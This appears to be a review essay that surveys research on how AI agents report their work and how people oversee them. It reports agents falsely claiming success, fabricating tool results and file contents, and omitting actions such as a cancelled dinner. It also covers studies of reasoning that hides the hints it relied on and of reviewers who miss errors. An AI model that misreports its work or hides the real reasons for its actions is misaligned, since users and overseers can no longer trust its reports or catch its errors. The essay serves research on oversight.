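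Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had inaccurately reported its own work. That share grew over time, even as episodes of all kinds became less frequent.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent mishandling a delegated task. Those posts described 6,623 separate failures. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent gave an inaccurate account of its own actions, which the paper calls "execution misrepresentation". This percentage is a share of the failures people chose to write about. Like the figure from Tang and colleagues, it does not measure how many tasks end in a false report.

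Both counts also include only the cases that somebody noticed. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who expected the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. Execution misrepresentation was among the failures they considered both severe and hard to notice.

These results are not fully independent. Tang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich all used sessions from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues used Tang and colleagues' annotations to find disputed claims.

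### Bookings, refunds and personal apps

Most of this evidence comes from coding. Developers can run tests and compare versions of a file to check an assistant's work, but a traveller has no equivalent for a changed itinerary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for recordings of other kinds of work to repeat their study on, but one promising collection included the agents' actions and nothing they said.

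Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 customer-service conversations between agents and simulated customers. The agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 48% of the retail tasks they failed. For example, an agent might announce a refund that the database had no record of. Since the agents failed about 22% of the airline tasks, roughly one airline conversation in ten ended with a false claim of success.

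In telecom, false claims occurred in only 3% of failures. The simulated customer could check the current state independently, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed problems before the conversation ended. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check and it also differed from the rest in other ways.

Advani also examined agents using simulated personal apps, including email, calendars and payments. The agents declared success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with an explicit status. They used old models, such as GPT-4o, and the sample excluded agent designs that always declared success, so the figure is a poor guide to current products.

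Some false reports begin with a misleading answer from another program. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had a model look up facts such as a bank balance or a flight's status, and made every lookup fail. In 14.10% of responses, the model either gave a value that the data didn't support or invented a restriction to explain why it had no answer. This never happened when the tool returned an error, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is well behind current ones, but the contrast matters for anyone who connects an assistant to a booking service. A false report is more likely if the service returns "ok" with an unreadable confirmation number than if it returns a plain error.

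An agent can also fabricate evidence for its false report. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes tests in which 11 agents faced broken tools and missing files. In one pattern, an agent that could not download a file invented the contents, saved them under the expected name and reported success. A user who checked the folder would find the file, but a detailed log would show that the agent had written it itself.

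### How much a good summary should leave out

A fair objection is that a summary is supposed to omit some details. A report that mentioned all 59 actions in a typical coding session would be as long as the log and no easier to read.

Data from web tasks support the objection. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 tasks in which agents searched or used websites. Agents took an average of 12.26 steps, and two researchers judged that a person needed only 3.09 of them to check the answer. The rest were scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. A report that mentioned exactly the useful steps would have an omission score of about 0.75. The 0.906 that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found is therefore not by itself proof of bad reporting, because their measure gives an abandoned search the same weight as an action that affects the user, such as cancelling a dinner.

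But the objection doesn't excuse the undisclosed gaps that Smyth and colleagues found. A reader who asked for a review of every file needs to know that the agent skipped some, and the agent can say so in one sentence. In the trip example, the first five calls only read or searched, and few users would miss them. A report could cover the other seven, which changed something, in two sentences and would still omit 5/12 of the log, or 0.42. An omission matters if the call had effects the user would want to know about, but no study here directly measured whether omitted calls had such effects.

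### Tying each claim to the log

One remedy is to attach evidence to each statement in a report. Wang and colleagues found in their survey that existing systems often record tool calls or sources but rarely connect them to individual claims.

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a system for tracing a coding agent's claims back to the records of its session. It copies the records and arranges them in a graph, with labelled links for relations such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report, follow the links to the action or test behind it, and open the original record. Ordinary software extracts the records, but a model groups and links them and can make mistakes, so the system keeps the originals visible. Kim and colleagues demonstrated it on two coding sessions and did not test it with users.

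For web tasks, software by Zhang and colleagues reopens the pages the agent relied on, with its search filters still applied and the relevant text highlighted. The software missed about one in seven of the pages human annotators marked as evidence, and about one in five of the pages it selected were not evidence.

A second model can also check the claims automatically. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the records from before the report. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 9% of its alarms were false. The same underlying model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Advani tested models as judges on a different task, telling false successes from real ones, and they did worse still. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, largely because they took confident closing language as a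 sign of completion.

Claims about outcomes are harder to link to the log than claims about single actions. "I changed your hotel dates" corresponds to one call, but "Everything is confirmed" needs a link to a later check, such as a call that read the booking back. About a third of the claims in the SWE-chat reports were about outcomes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark outcome claims that have no check in the log. Even when a link is correct, the log entry it leads to may contain errors.

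Sethi and colleagues tested a much simpler measure. They added one sentence to the model's instructions, requiring it to say before answering whether the lookup had succeeded or failed. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. This worked for single lookups, but in a task with a dozen actions there is much more to misreport.

All of these remedies start from what the assistant said, so they do little about what it left out. Training could make omissions worse, since Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours saying less. The matching also has to run from the log to the report. If the host program can distinguish calls that change something from calls that only read, it can list every change that the report doesn't mention. For the message about the flight, the hotel and the two meetings, that list would consist of the cancelled dinner, the message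 to the colleague and the note about the user's back.

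## Explanations of why the assistant acted

A traveller who has matched the assistant's report against the log knows that the assistant cancelled Wednesday's dinner. The log is much less help in explaining why, because the choice took place inside the model, where the host program can't observe it. Anyone explaining the choice has to use other material, and the possible errors in the explanation depend on which material they use.

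For the invented trip, a useful explanation would show the user the model's mistaken guess that landing at 15:00 ruled out a dinner at 19:30.

### What each kind of explanation is made from

Before starting work, the model can write a plan based on the request and whatever it has read so far. If it hasn't opened the calendar yet, the plan may contain only "sort out any clashes". A later plan that includes "cancel Wednesday's dinner" would let the user object in time, but it wouldn't explain the reason for cancelling. Bansal and colleagues suggest reserving detail for steps the user wouldn't expect. That requires the model to predict what will surprise the user, and in this example it had already misjudged what the user wanted.

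Running commentary can come from the host program or the model. The host program can generate a label such as "Cancelling reservation" from the tool call. This label is as accurate as the log and, like the log, gives no reason for the action. The model can write a remark between calls, such as "You'll be travelling on Wednesday, so I'm freeing up the evening." That remark exposes the mistake, but only to somebody who is watching and can pick it out. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work to catch errors, but the group mostly described what they saw as illegible.

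Many current models also write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A sentence such as "They arrive Wednesday, so they can't make the dinner" is most likely to appear there, and most of the research on explanations concerns whether such sentences can be believed.

Listing an agent's assumptions takes more processing. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second assistant that reads the conversation and the agent's reasoning and unfinished work, then lists decisions the agent made without instructions. For the trip, one line might read "Assumed you can't attend dinner on the day you arrive", which the traveller needs to know. In a test with 16 people who made web apps and videos, the lists helped participants notice gaps in their requests, although their mental workload also rose. A model infers the list from text, so the list can miss an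 assumption or include one that played no part in the agent's decisions.

The log itself can provide links to evidence by tying the cancellation to the friend's email and the flight result. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a similar automatic check. It replays an agent's steps and tests whether the agent looked up what it needed, chose the right target and used the results that earlier steps had actually returned, without reading any hidden reasoning. In the dinner example, the links would show a correct reservation number but no result showing that the user couldn't attend. The user could see that a justification was missing but would still have to guess what the model had relied on instead.

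The user can also ask, "Why did you cancel the table instead of asking me?" Bansal and colleagues trace this kind of question to research on automated planning, which includes methods for explaining why a planner chose one plan over another. A language model typically answers by writing new text after it has acted, and that text may not give the real reason. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes tests on 45,000 samples from three models, in which researchers inserted sentences into the model's reasoning and the model processed them as its own. The insertions reliably changed the models' final answers, but when the researchers asked the models about this influence, their answers systematically omitted it. The assistant might therefore tell the user that it cancelled the table to avoid a no-show fee, whether or not a fee affected the decision.

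An experiment can better explain why an assistant acted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) explain a model's behaviour by editing the prompt and running the model again. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors. In the dinner example, a developer could replay the task in a simulation, add the sentence "The flight lands four and a half hours before dinner", and count how often the assistant still cancelled. A full investigation cost the researchers one or two dollars, which is cheap for a serious dispute but a lot to spend on every changed booking.

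Finally, an interface can offer summaries at several levels, starting with one sentence, then a list of changes, then every call. Bansal and colleagues propose this sort of overview for cases like a 100-page report, where nobody can check everything. A summary adds no new information about causes. The traveller would find the dinner only if the top level mentioned it or prompted them to open the next.

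### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

An explanation of an action is faithful if it matches what caused the action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this more precisely for written reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. If the assistant would have cancelled the dinner whatever its reasoning contained, the sentence about arrival times would not be necessary, however sensible it sounded.

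Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's choice, so researchers usually introduce a possible cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to (A), the hint probably mattered, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can act on such hints without mentioning them in their explanations, as Wang (2026) recounts in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*.

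Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* measured how often models' reasoning mentioned hints they had used. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Anthropic also reported that reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

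Both models are now old. In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. Anthropic's safety reports had suggested that its newer models hardly used hints any more, but every model in the rerun still followed some. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models did, and their reasoning rarely mentioned them. All thirty models' reasoning mentioned wrong hints more often than correct ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because users most need an explanation when the answer is wrong.

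The rerun also casts doubt on the precise figures. A model has to judge whether each piece of reasoning relies on the hint, and measured faithfulness was significantly lower when an older Claude model judged the same text than when a newer one did. The researcher could not reproduce the original results for DeepSeek R1, perhaps partly for this reason. Comparisons that use one judge throughout are therefore safer to rely on than any single percentage.

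The cue that decides what an assistant does is seldom in the user's request and more often in something the assistant reads, such as an email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions on which people disagree, along with text that revealed the user's leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails and notes, from which the model had to infer it.

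The researchers counted how often an answer followed the preference (the cue-following rate, CFR) and how often the reasoning behind those answers recorded a decision to do so (the verbalized commitment rate, VCR). The share of all cases in which the model followed the preference without recording the decision is then

CFR × (1 − VCR).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning omits the decision in 60% of those, the result is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In every model, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the text arrived through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also recorded the decision less often when the material was raw than when it was summarized. The friend's email about dinner is both raw and delivered by a tool, so it falls in the worst of the four conditions. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

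These were written answers after a single tool result, and the researchers did not prove in each case that the cue had caused the answer. Still, they identified a weakness that matters more for an assistant that reads mail than for a chatbot.

### From reasoning to action in longer tasks

Studies of agents that act repeatedly suggest that mismatches arise mainly between an agent's stated reasons and its decision. Wang had models play poker and write down their estimates, a betting rule, a decision and then an action. The action contradicted the stated decision in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. A cruder method, which searched the free text for phrases like "should raise", had given a mismatch rate of 22% to 26%, mostly because it counted options the model had considered and rejected.

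However, the stated decision did not always follow from the stated reasons. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning where it needed 16.7%, restated a rule that required a raise, and then only called. Errors of this kind made up a third of the mistakes Wang could classify for that model, but only 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Of Haiku's errors of this kind, 99.5% were on the cautious side. When an assistant writes "I'll cancel the dinner because they arrive that day", the stated action is therefore a far better guide to what it will do than the stated reason.

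An agent's written reasoning can still affect what it does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that move files, using pairs of tasks that differed only in whether one file had started out locked. In one set of pairs, the agent moved the locked file 4 times when it used its own reasoning, but 39 times when the researchers substituted the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version. Changing the actual history while keeping the reasoning fixed made a difference in at most two pairs. A wrong sentence in the reasoning can therefore cause a wrong action, and a user who spots one may have found the cause.

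How much a model's written reasoning affects its answer seems to depend on the difficulty of the choice. *Reasoning Theater* reports that researchers could often read a model's final answer from its internal activity well before the text appeared to reach it, especially on easier questions. However, passages where the model changed course coincided with large internal shifts. If the dinner was an easy case for the model, it may have written its reasoning after it had already settled on an answer.

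### The summary in front of the reasoning

Users of the leading products mostly can't read the reasoning itself. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it. A summary could turn "They arrive Wednesday, so they can't make the dinner" into "Adjusting Wednesday's plans to fit the new flight", which is accurate but leaves out the mistake. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, outsiders also can't tell whether the reasoning or the summary left it out. The Redwood rerun has this problem with all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models.

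People outside the companies cannot easily measure how much the summaries of reasoning omit, but a related comparison suggests that it could be a lot. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment on 12 models with visible reasoning, in which 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged a hint but only 28.6% of the answers did. The count relied on keywords, and the experiment examined answers rather than summaries, although both are written for the user.

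Companies have a case for summarising a model's reasoning. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning as the hardest to follow and the most tiring of the formats tested. They also rated it the least faithful, even though the summaries they preferred are one step further from whatever the model computed, so readers evidently judge faithfulness by clarity.

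### What long reasoning does to the reader

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested how an AI's reasoning text affects people solving problems. They gave 559 people ten logic questions in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that answered five of the ten correctly. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning first and pressed a button to reveal the answer.

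| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who read the full reasoning scored lowest and overestimated their scores the most. Their estimates were no higher than anyone else's, so they overestimated more because they did worse and didn't notice. Both kinds of reasoning raised trust without improving results.

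GPT-5 produced both the summaries and the answers shown alone, so differences between models don't affect that comparison. The full reasoning came from another model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's is hidden. The researchers chose questions on which the two models scored equally, but the writing differed in more than length, and only the participants shown full reasoning had to press a button to get the answer. It is therefore less certain that long reasoning does harm than that summaries fail to help.

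Palod and colleagues tested whether people can tell when the AI is wrong, which is closer to the traveller's question. Participants judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems that few participants could solve themselves. The middle column below is calculated from the study's precision and recall figures.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
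|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this better for one-sided explanations than for full reasoning, which led people to accept many more right answers but hardly any more wrong ones. Only showing people arguments for and against the answer noticeably lowered their acceptance of wrong answers, from 53% to 47%, but with 25 people per group, that is a difference of about six answers.

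### Can an unfaithful explanation still be useful?

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint tests. They argue that a model's computation is spread over many parallel operations and any account of it in sentences has to leave things out, so an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being false. In some models, more than half the explanations that failed the hint test passed at least one other test of faithfulness. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that the reasoning in these experiments is often more than a story made up afterwards, and that a model may omit an influence because mentioning it wouldn't help with the task.

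This is a good defence of reading the model's written reasoning to look for mistakes. The sentence about arrival times would be useful to the traveller without a full account of the model's computation, even if the friend's email had also influenced the model in some way the text never mentioned.

The case for showing an assistant's reasoning is weaker when users rely on that reasoning to decide whether to accept an action. The explanation may omit the very thing the user would object to, and the user can't tell from the text that anything is missing. The wording can also sway people independently of the evidence. For example, "I cancelled the dinner to keep your arrival day manageable" is fluent and considerate but gives the traveller nothing to check. *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), a study with 68 participants, found that adding expressions of certainty to an explanation increased trust.

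An explanation is safest to use when it includes a claim the user can check against something else. A traveller who knows the flight lands at three will see at once that "You'll arrive too late for dinner" is false. The format with arguments on both sides has the same advantage, because it makes the model look for the objection. In the dinner example, the argument in favour would be that the user is travelling that day, and the argument against would be that the flight lands four and a half hours before the reservation.

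## Whether people find the errors when they are shown the steps

People who hand over a task often don't know enough to check the answer easily. To catch a mistake, they have to find it in the trace, which is whatever the interface shows of the assistant's steps: descriptions of actions, comments, screenshots and summaries.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find an agent's errors when they are shown its steps. Each study had 12 participants. All worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a research assistant from Microsoft that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI shows its plan, a line of text for every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

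### Small mistakes in everyday tasks

In the first study, participants had the assistant run three tasks at once: add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, save every tuna appetizer from a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers were wrong. In each case, the assistant made a mistake and the participant did not correct it.

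The participant with the wrong pizza order had also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the assistant failed to find the youth price and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The assistant also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the assistant asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

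Participants who noticed something odd did not always investigate. One saw that the assistant was not on the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust the answer anyway.

### Flowchart, citations or checklist

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so for the second study the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary was a short justification of the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, followed by the assistant's assumptions, for example that a museum membership need not cover guests.

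Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged nine finished answers, three with each kind of summary. Two of every three answers were wrong. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
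| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification and also took longest with it. But each summary had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

For all three, reviewing the finished answer took between six and a half and nearly nine minutes. Before each review, participants guessed how long the task would take them by hand, and their guesses averaged between seven and eight minutes. The comparison is rough because the review times include thinking aloud and the scale for the guesses stopped at "10+", but on tasks like these a careful check may save little time over doing the work oneself.

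### Why a sensible process is weak evidence

The most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the assistant's process looked reasonable. Six of the 12 gave this kind of reason, and one wrote that they might have followed a similar process themselves.

An assistant can follow a good plan and still give a wrong answer. To find family hikes in Yellowstone, a sensible assistant would look up the highly rated trails, open the reviews and pick out those written by parents. If it misreads one review, the outline of its steps looks nearly the same as if it had read them all correctly. Looking at the outline can therefore expose a missing step, but not a step that the assistant carried out badly. One participant did catch an error this way, because the assistant had never checked whether a reviewer had a child.

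In terms of probability, a reasonable-looking process should change someone's mind only to the extent that it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones:

odds after looking = odds before × P(looks reasonable | right) / P(looks reasonable | wrong)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones come from a process that looks reasonable. Right answers are then 1.12 times as likely as wrong ones to have such a process, so seeing it should raise a person's confidence in an answer from 50% to about 53%. Participants who cited the process as their reason for accepting an answer treated it as much stronger evidence than that.

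Some people also accepted a wrong answer because they could see that it had supporting screenshots, and several didn't open all of them. Hiding the process didn't solve the problem, though. With the specification, participants complained of losing the context, and they went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations.

### A better interface, and what 12 people can show

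For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on a requirement or an assumption showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with one close to the original. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

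| | Original | New | Effect size g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements correct | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread of the data, so that seconds and confidence ratings can go on one scale. For two separate groups of measurements, it is

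g = (M₂ − M₁) / s × (1 − 3 / (4·df − 1)),

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and df is the number of measurements minus two. The last factor corrects a slight exaggeration in small samples. Participants found 13 errors with each interface, and s was about 62 seconds, so the time saving works out as (230 − 271)/62 × 0.97, or about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

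Each interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For time, the range runs from a very large saving to a slight slowdown. For accuracy, it runs from moderate harm to a large benefit, so the study did not detect an improvement but is too small to rule one out. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and that effect was the largest of several compared. A sample of this size is good for discovering how people go wrong but does not measure the extent well.

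The raw counts are more informative than g here. With each interface, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers. They made two more correct judgements with the new interface, but only because they accepted more of the right answers. The case for transparency is therefore weak where it relies on people finding the error, however complete the record is. These participants also knew they were there to look for errors and could use the web, and several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

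The green ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and deliberately based them on the trace, so the interface ticked requirements that the assistant had wrongly reported as met. A product would have to generate the ticks and the list of assumptions automatically. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for part of that task. It tests whether monitoring software can identify consequential choices that the user never saw.

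### Checking the wrong thing

People can work hard at a review and still miss the error. In the third study, participants often checked whatever had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, while the error was somewhere else. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes the same habit among people reviewing an agent's code with a planted defect. To find the defect, they had to identify what could fail, produce evidence that would expose it, and interpret that evidence correctly. One participant ran the available tests, saw them pass and assumed the code was correct. Some produced output that revealed the defect but misread the output.

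In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for following long agent runs, eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced. They were faster than with the comparison interface, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The trace contained the answers to those questions, so results like this don't show whether people would catch errors that depend on information outside the trace, such as whether a traveller still wants to go to dinner.

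### Reviewing a workflow and using it again

Wu and colleagues found a clearer improvement with a different kind of display. Their software, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a graph in which each node is an operation and each line shows where an operation's output went. The user can open a node to see its inputs and outputs, change it, and run it again. In 15 of 23 sessions with the graph, participants recognised that the task had gone wrong, compared with 7 of 23 sessions with only the chat, the progress list and the output files.

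| Error in the finished task | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Never wrote the list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Read the old customer reviews but didn't filter them out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. The missing book list appeared as a missing branch, and one participant reasoned that there should have been three branches because there were three sheets to fill. The fictional place was a detail inside one document, and the graph gave no particular reason to doubt it.

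Participants who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, assumed that everything had worked, and compared this to trusting the summary on a bank statement. Participants who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the original request, were right in 17 of 23 sessions.

Two differences may explain why this result looks so much better than the one for Magentic-UI. The comparison condition here had no detailed trace, so there was more room to improve. Every task also contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether the graph also makes people reject good work.

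Participants could also adapt the graph they had reviewed for a similar task, such as screening the same candidates for another job. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph, and in 13 of 23 when they wrote a new prompt with the old one in front of them. They took an average of 6 minutes 12 seconds with the graph and 5 minutes 24 seconds with the prompt. Neither difference was statistically significant, so reusing the graph is at best a modest benefit for the time spent reviewing it.

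### Taking part while the work is under way

All of this concerns finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also set limits beforehand, plan jointly with the agent, and watch it as it runs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% reviewed its changes step by step.

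In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue for involving users while the agent works. They first had eight people use a simple prototype that paused at every step. Participants liked being able to correct a single step, but five hesitated because they couldn't predict how a correction would affect later steps.

The finished system, PISTA, stops when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups the minor operations in between. At each stop, the user sees the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills, and can ask a question or request a change. If a change affects later steps, PISTA redoes them on a separate branch and keeps the original so the user can compare the two.

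Sixteen people did one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with a plain version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They understood the work much better with PISTA, and their accounts of what the agent had done included 4.38 relevant points on average, against 2.94 with the plain version. They also wrote shorter prompts and identified more problems per session, 2.12 against 1.75. This count includes problems the software pointed out. But their spreadsheets were hardly more correct, with 53% of subtasks completed against 50%.

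*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) goes further and leaves the actions to the user. Its system, DOMSteer, guides people through a web application on the page itself. People using DOMSteer got every task right, compared with 91.7% for people helped by a chat assistant and 79.2% for an agent working alone. The agent was the fastest. Most of the difference in accuracy came from one of the two applications. Nobody reviewed the agent's work afterwards, so the experiment doesn't compare guiding people through a task with having them check an agent's work.

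### Working out when to check

Users can approve every step, look only at the end, or check on some schedule in between. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model to choose among the schedules in between. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Participants typically compared the final screen with what they expected. If it was wrong, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did, as when the list of actions gave 4 July as a start date but the screenshot showed 9 July.

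The model assumes that once a step is wrong, everything after it is wrong too. A simplified version shows how it works. Take a stretch of n steps with one check at the end, and let each step be right with probability p, provided the ones before it were. Counting only the first error, the expected cost in time is

C(n) = c + Σ p^(m−1) (1 − p) [m·d + (n − m + 1)·r], summed over m from 1 to n.

Here c is the time for a check, d the time to inspect one step while looking for an error, and r the time to redo one step. The term p^(m−1)(1 − p) is the probability that the first error is at step m. The user then inspects m steps to find it, and the agent redoes that step and all the later ones in the stretch.

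The next table applies this to an invented task of 12 steps, where a check takes 10 seconds and inspecting a step takes 5 seconds. The checks are evenly spaced, and the last always comes at the end of the task.

| Number of checks | Steps 95% reliable, 10 s to redo | Steps 99% reliable, 10 s to redo | Steps 95% reliable, 60 s to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 s | 21 s | 220 s |
| 2 | 48 s | 26 s | 145 s |
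| 3 | 51 s | 34 s | 122 s |
| 4 | 57 s | 44 s | 115 s |
| 6 | 73 s | 63 s | 117 s |
| 12 | 129 s | 122 s | 159 s |

In the first case, two checks are best. With a more reliable agent, a single check at the end takes less effort, because most intermediate checks would find nothing. When steps are slow to redo, four checks are worthwhile. The full model also allows reliability and effort to vary from step to step, and allows for further errors after a correction. It calculates the best schedule by working backwards from the last step.

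Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people, using simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Average completion time fell from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229 seconds with the model's checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred the extra checks. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the checks would save less time with an agent that rarely fails.

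Nearly all of the 36 seconds saved must have been time the agent would have spent redoing steps, rather than the user's own effort. Time spent tracing errors fell by 17%, but it averaged only 22 seconds to begin with, and the extra checks took additional time. The saving is a real gain for a user who sits and waits, but a user who is doing something else would barely notice it and would have to come back in the middle for a check.

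The model's most doubtful assumption is that a check always reveals any error. The people judging Magentic-UI's answers missed almost half of the errors. In the model, missing an error at an intermediate check does extra damage, because the user then treats every step up to that point as verified and looks for errors only in later steps.

The model also measures only time, but the harm from a message to the wrong person goes beyond the seconds needed to send another. The researchers recommend a mandatory check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is.

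### Review afterwards or involvement during the work

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. They argue that a finished result hides the choices behind it, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the agent's logic when there is the most of it. The aquarium task supports their argument. Only the user can say whether the family lives in Washington, and it is far easier to answer that question when it comes up than to notice it later in a column of prices.

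But their experiment compared involvement with a bare summary. Nobody has yet compared it with a good review display such as Trace2Flow, using the same tasks and a mixture of right and wrong results. Until somebody does, the claim that involvement works better than a good review display is a plausible hypothesis, weakly supported by the participants' belief that they caught errors they would otherwise have missed.

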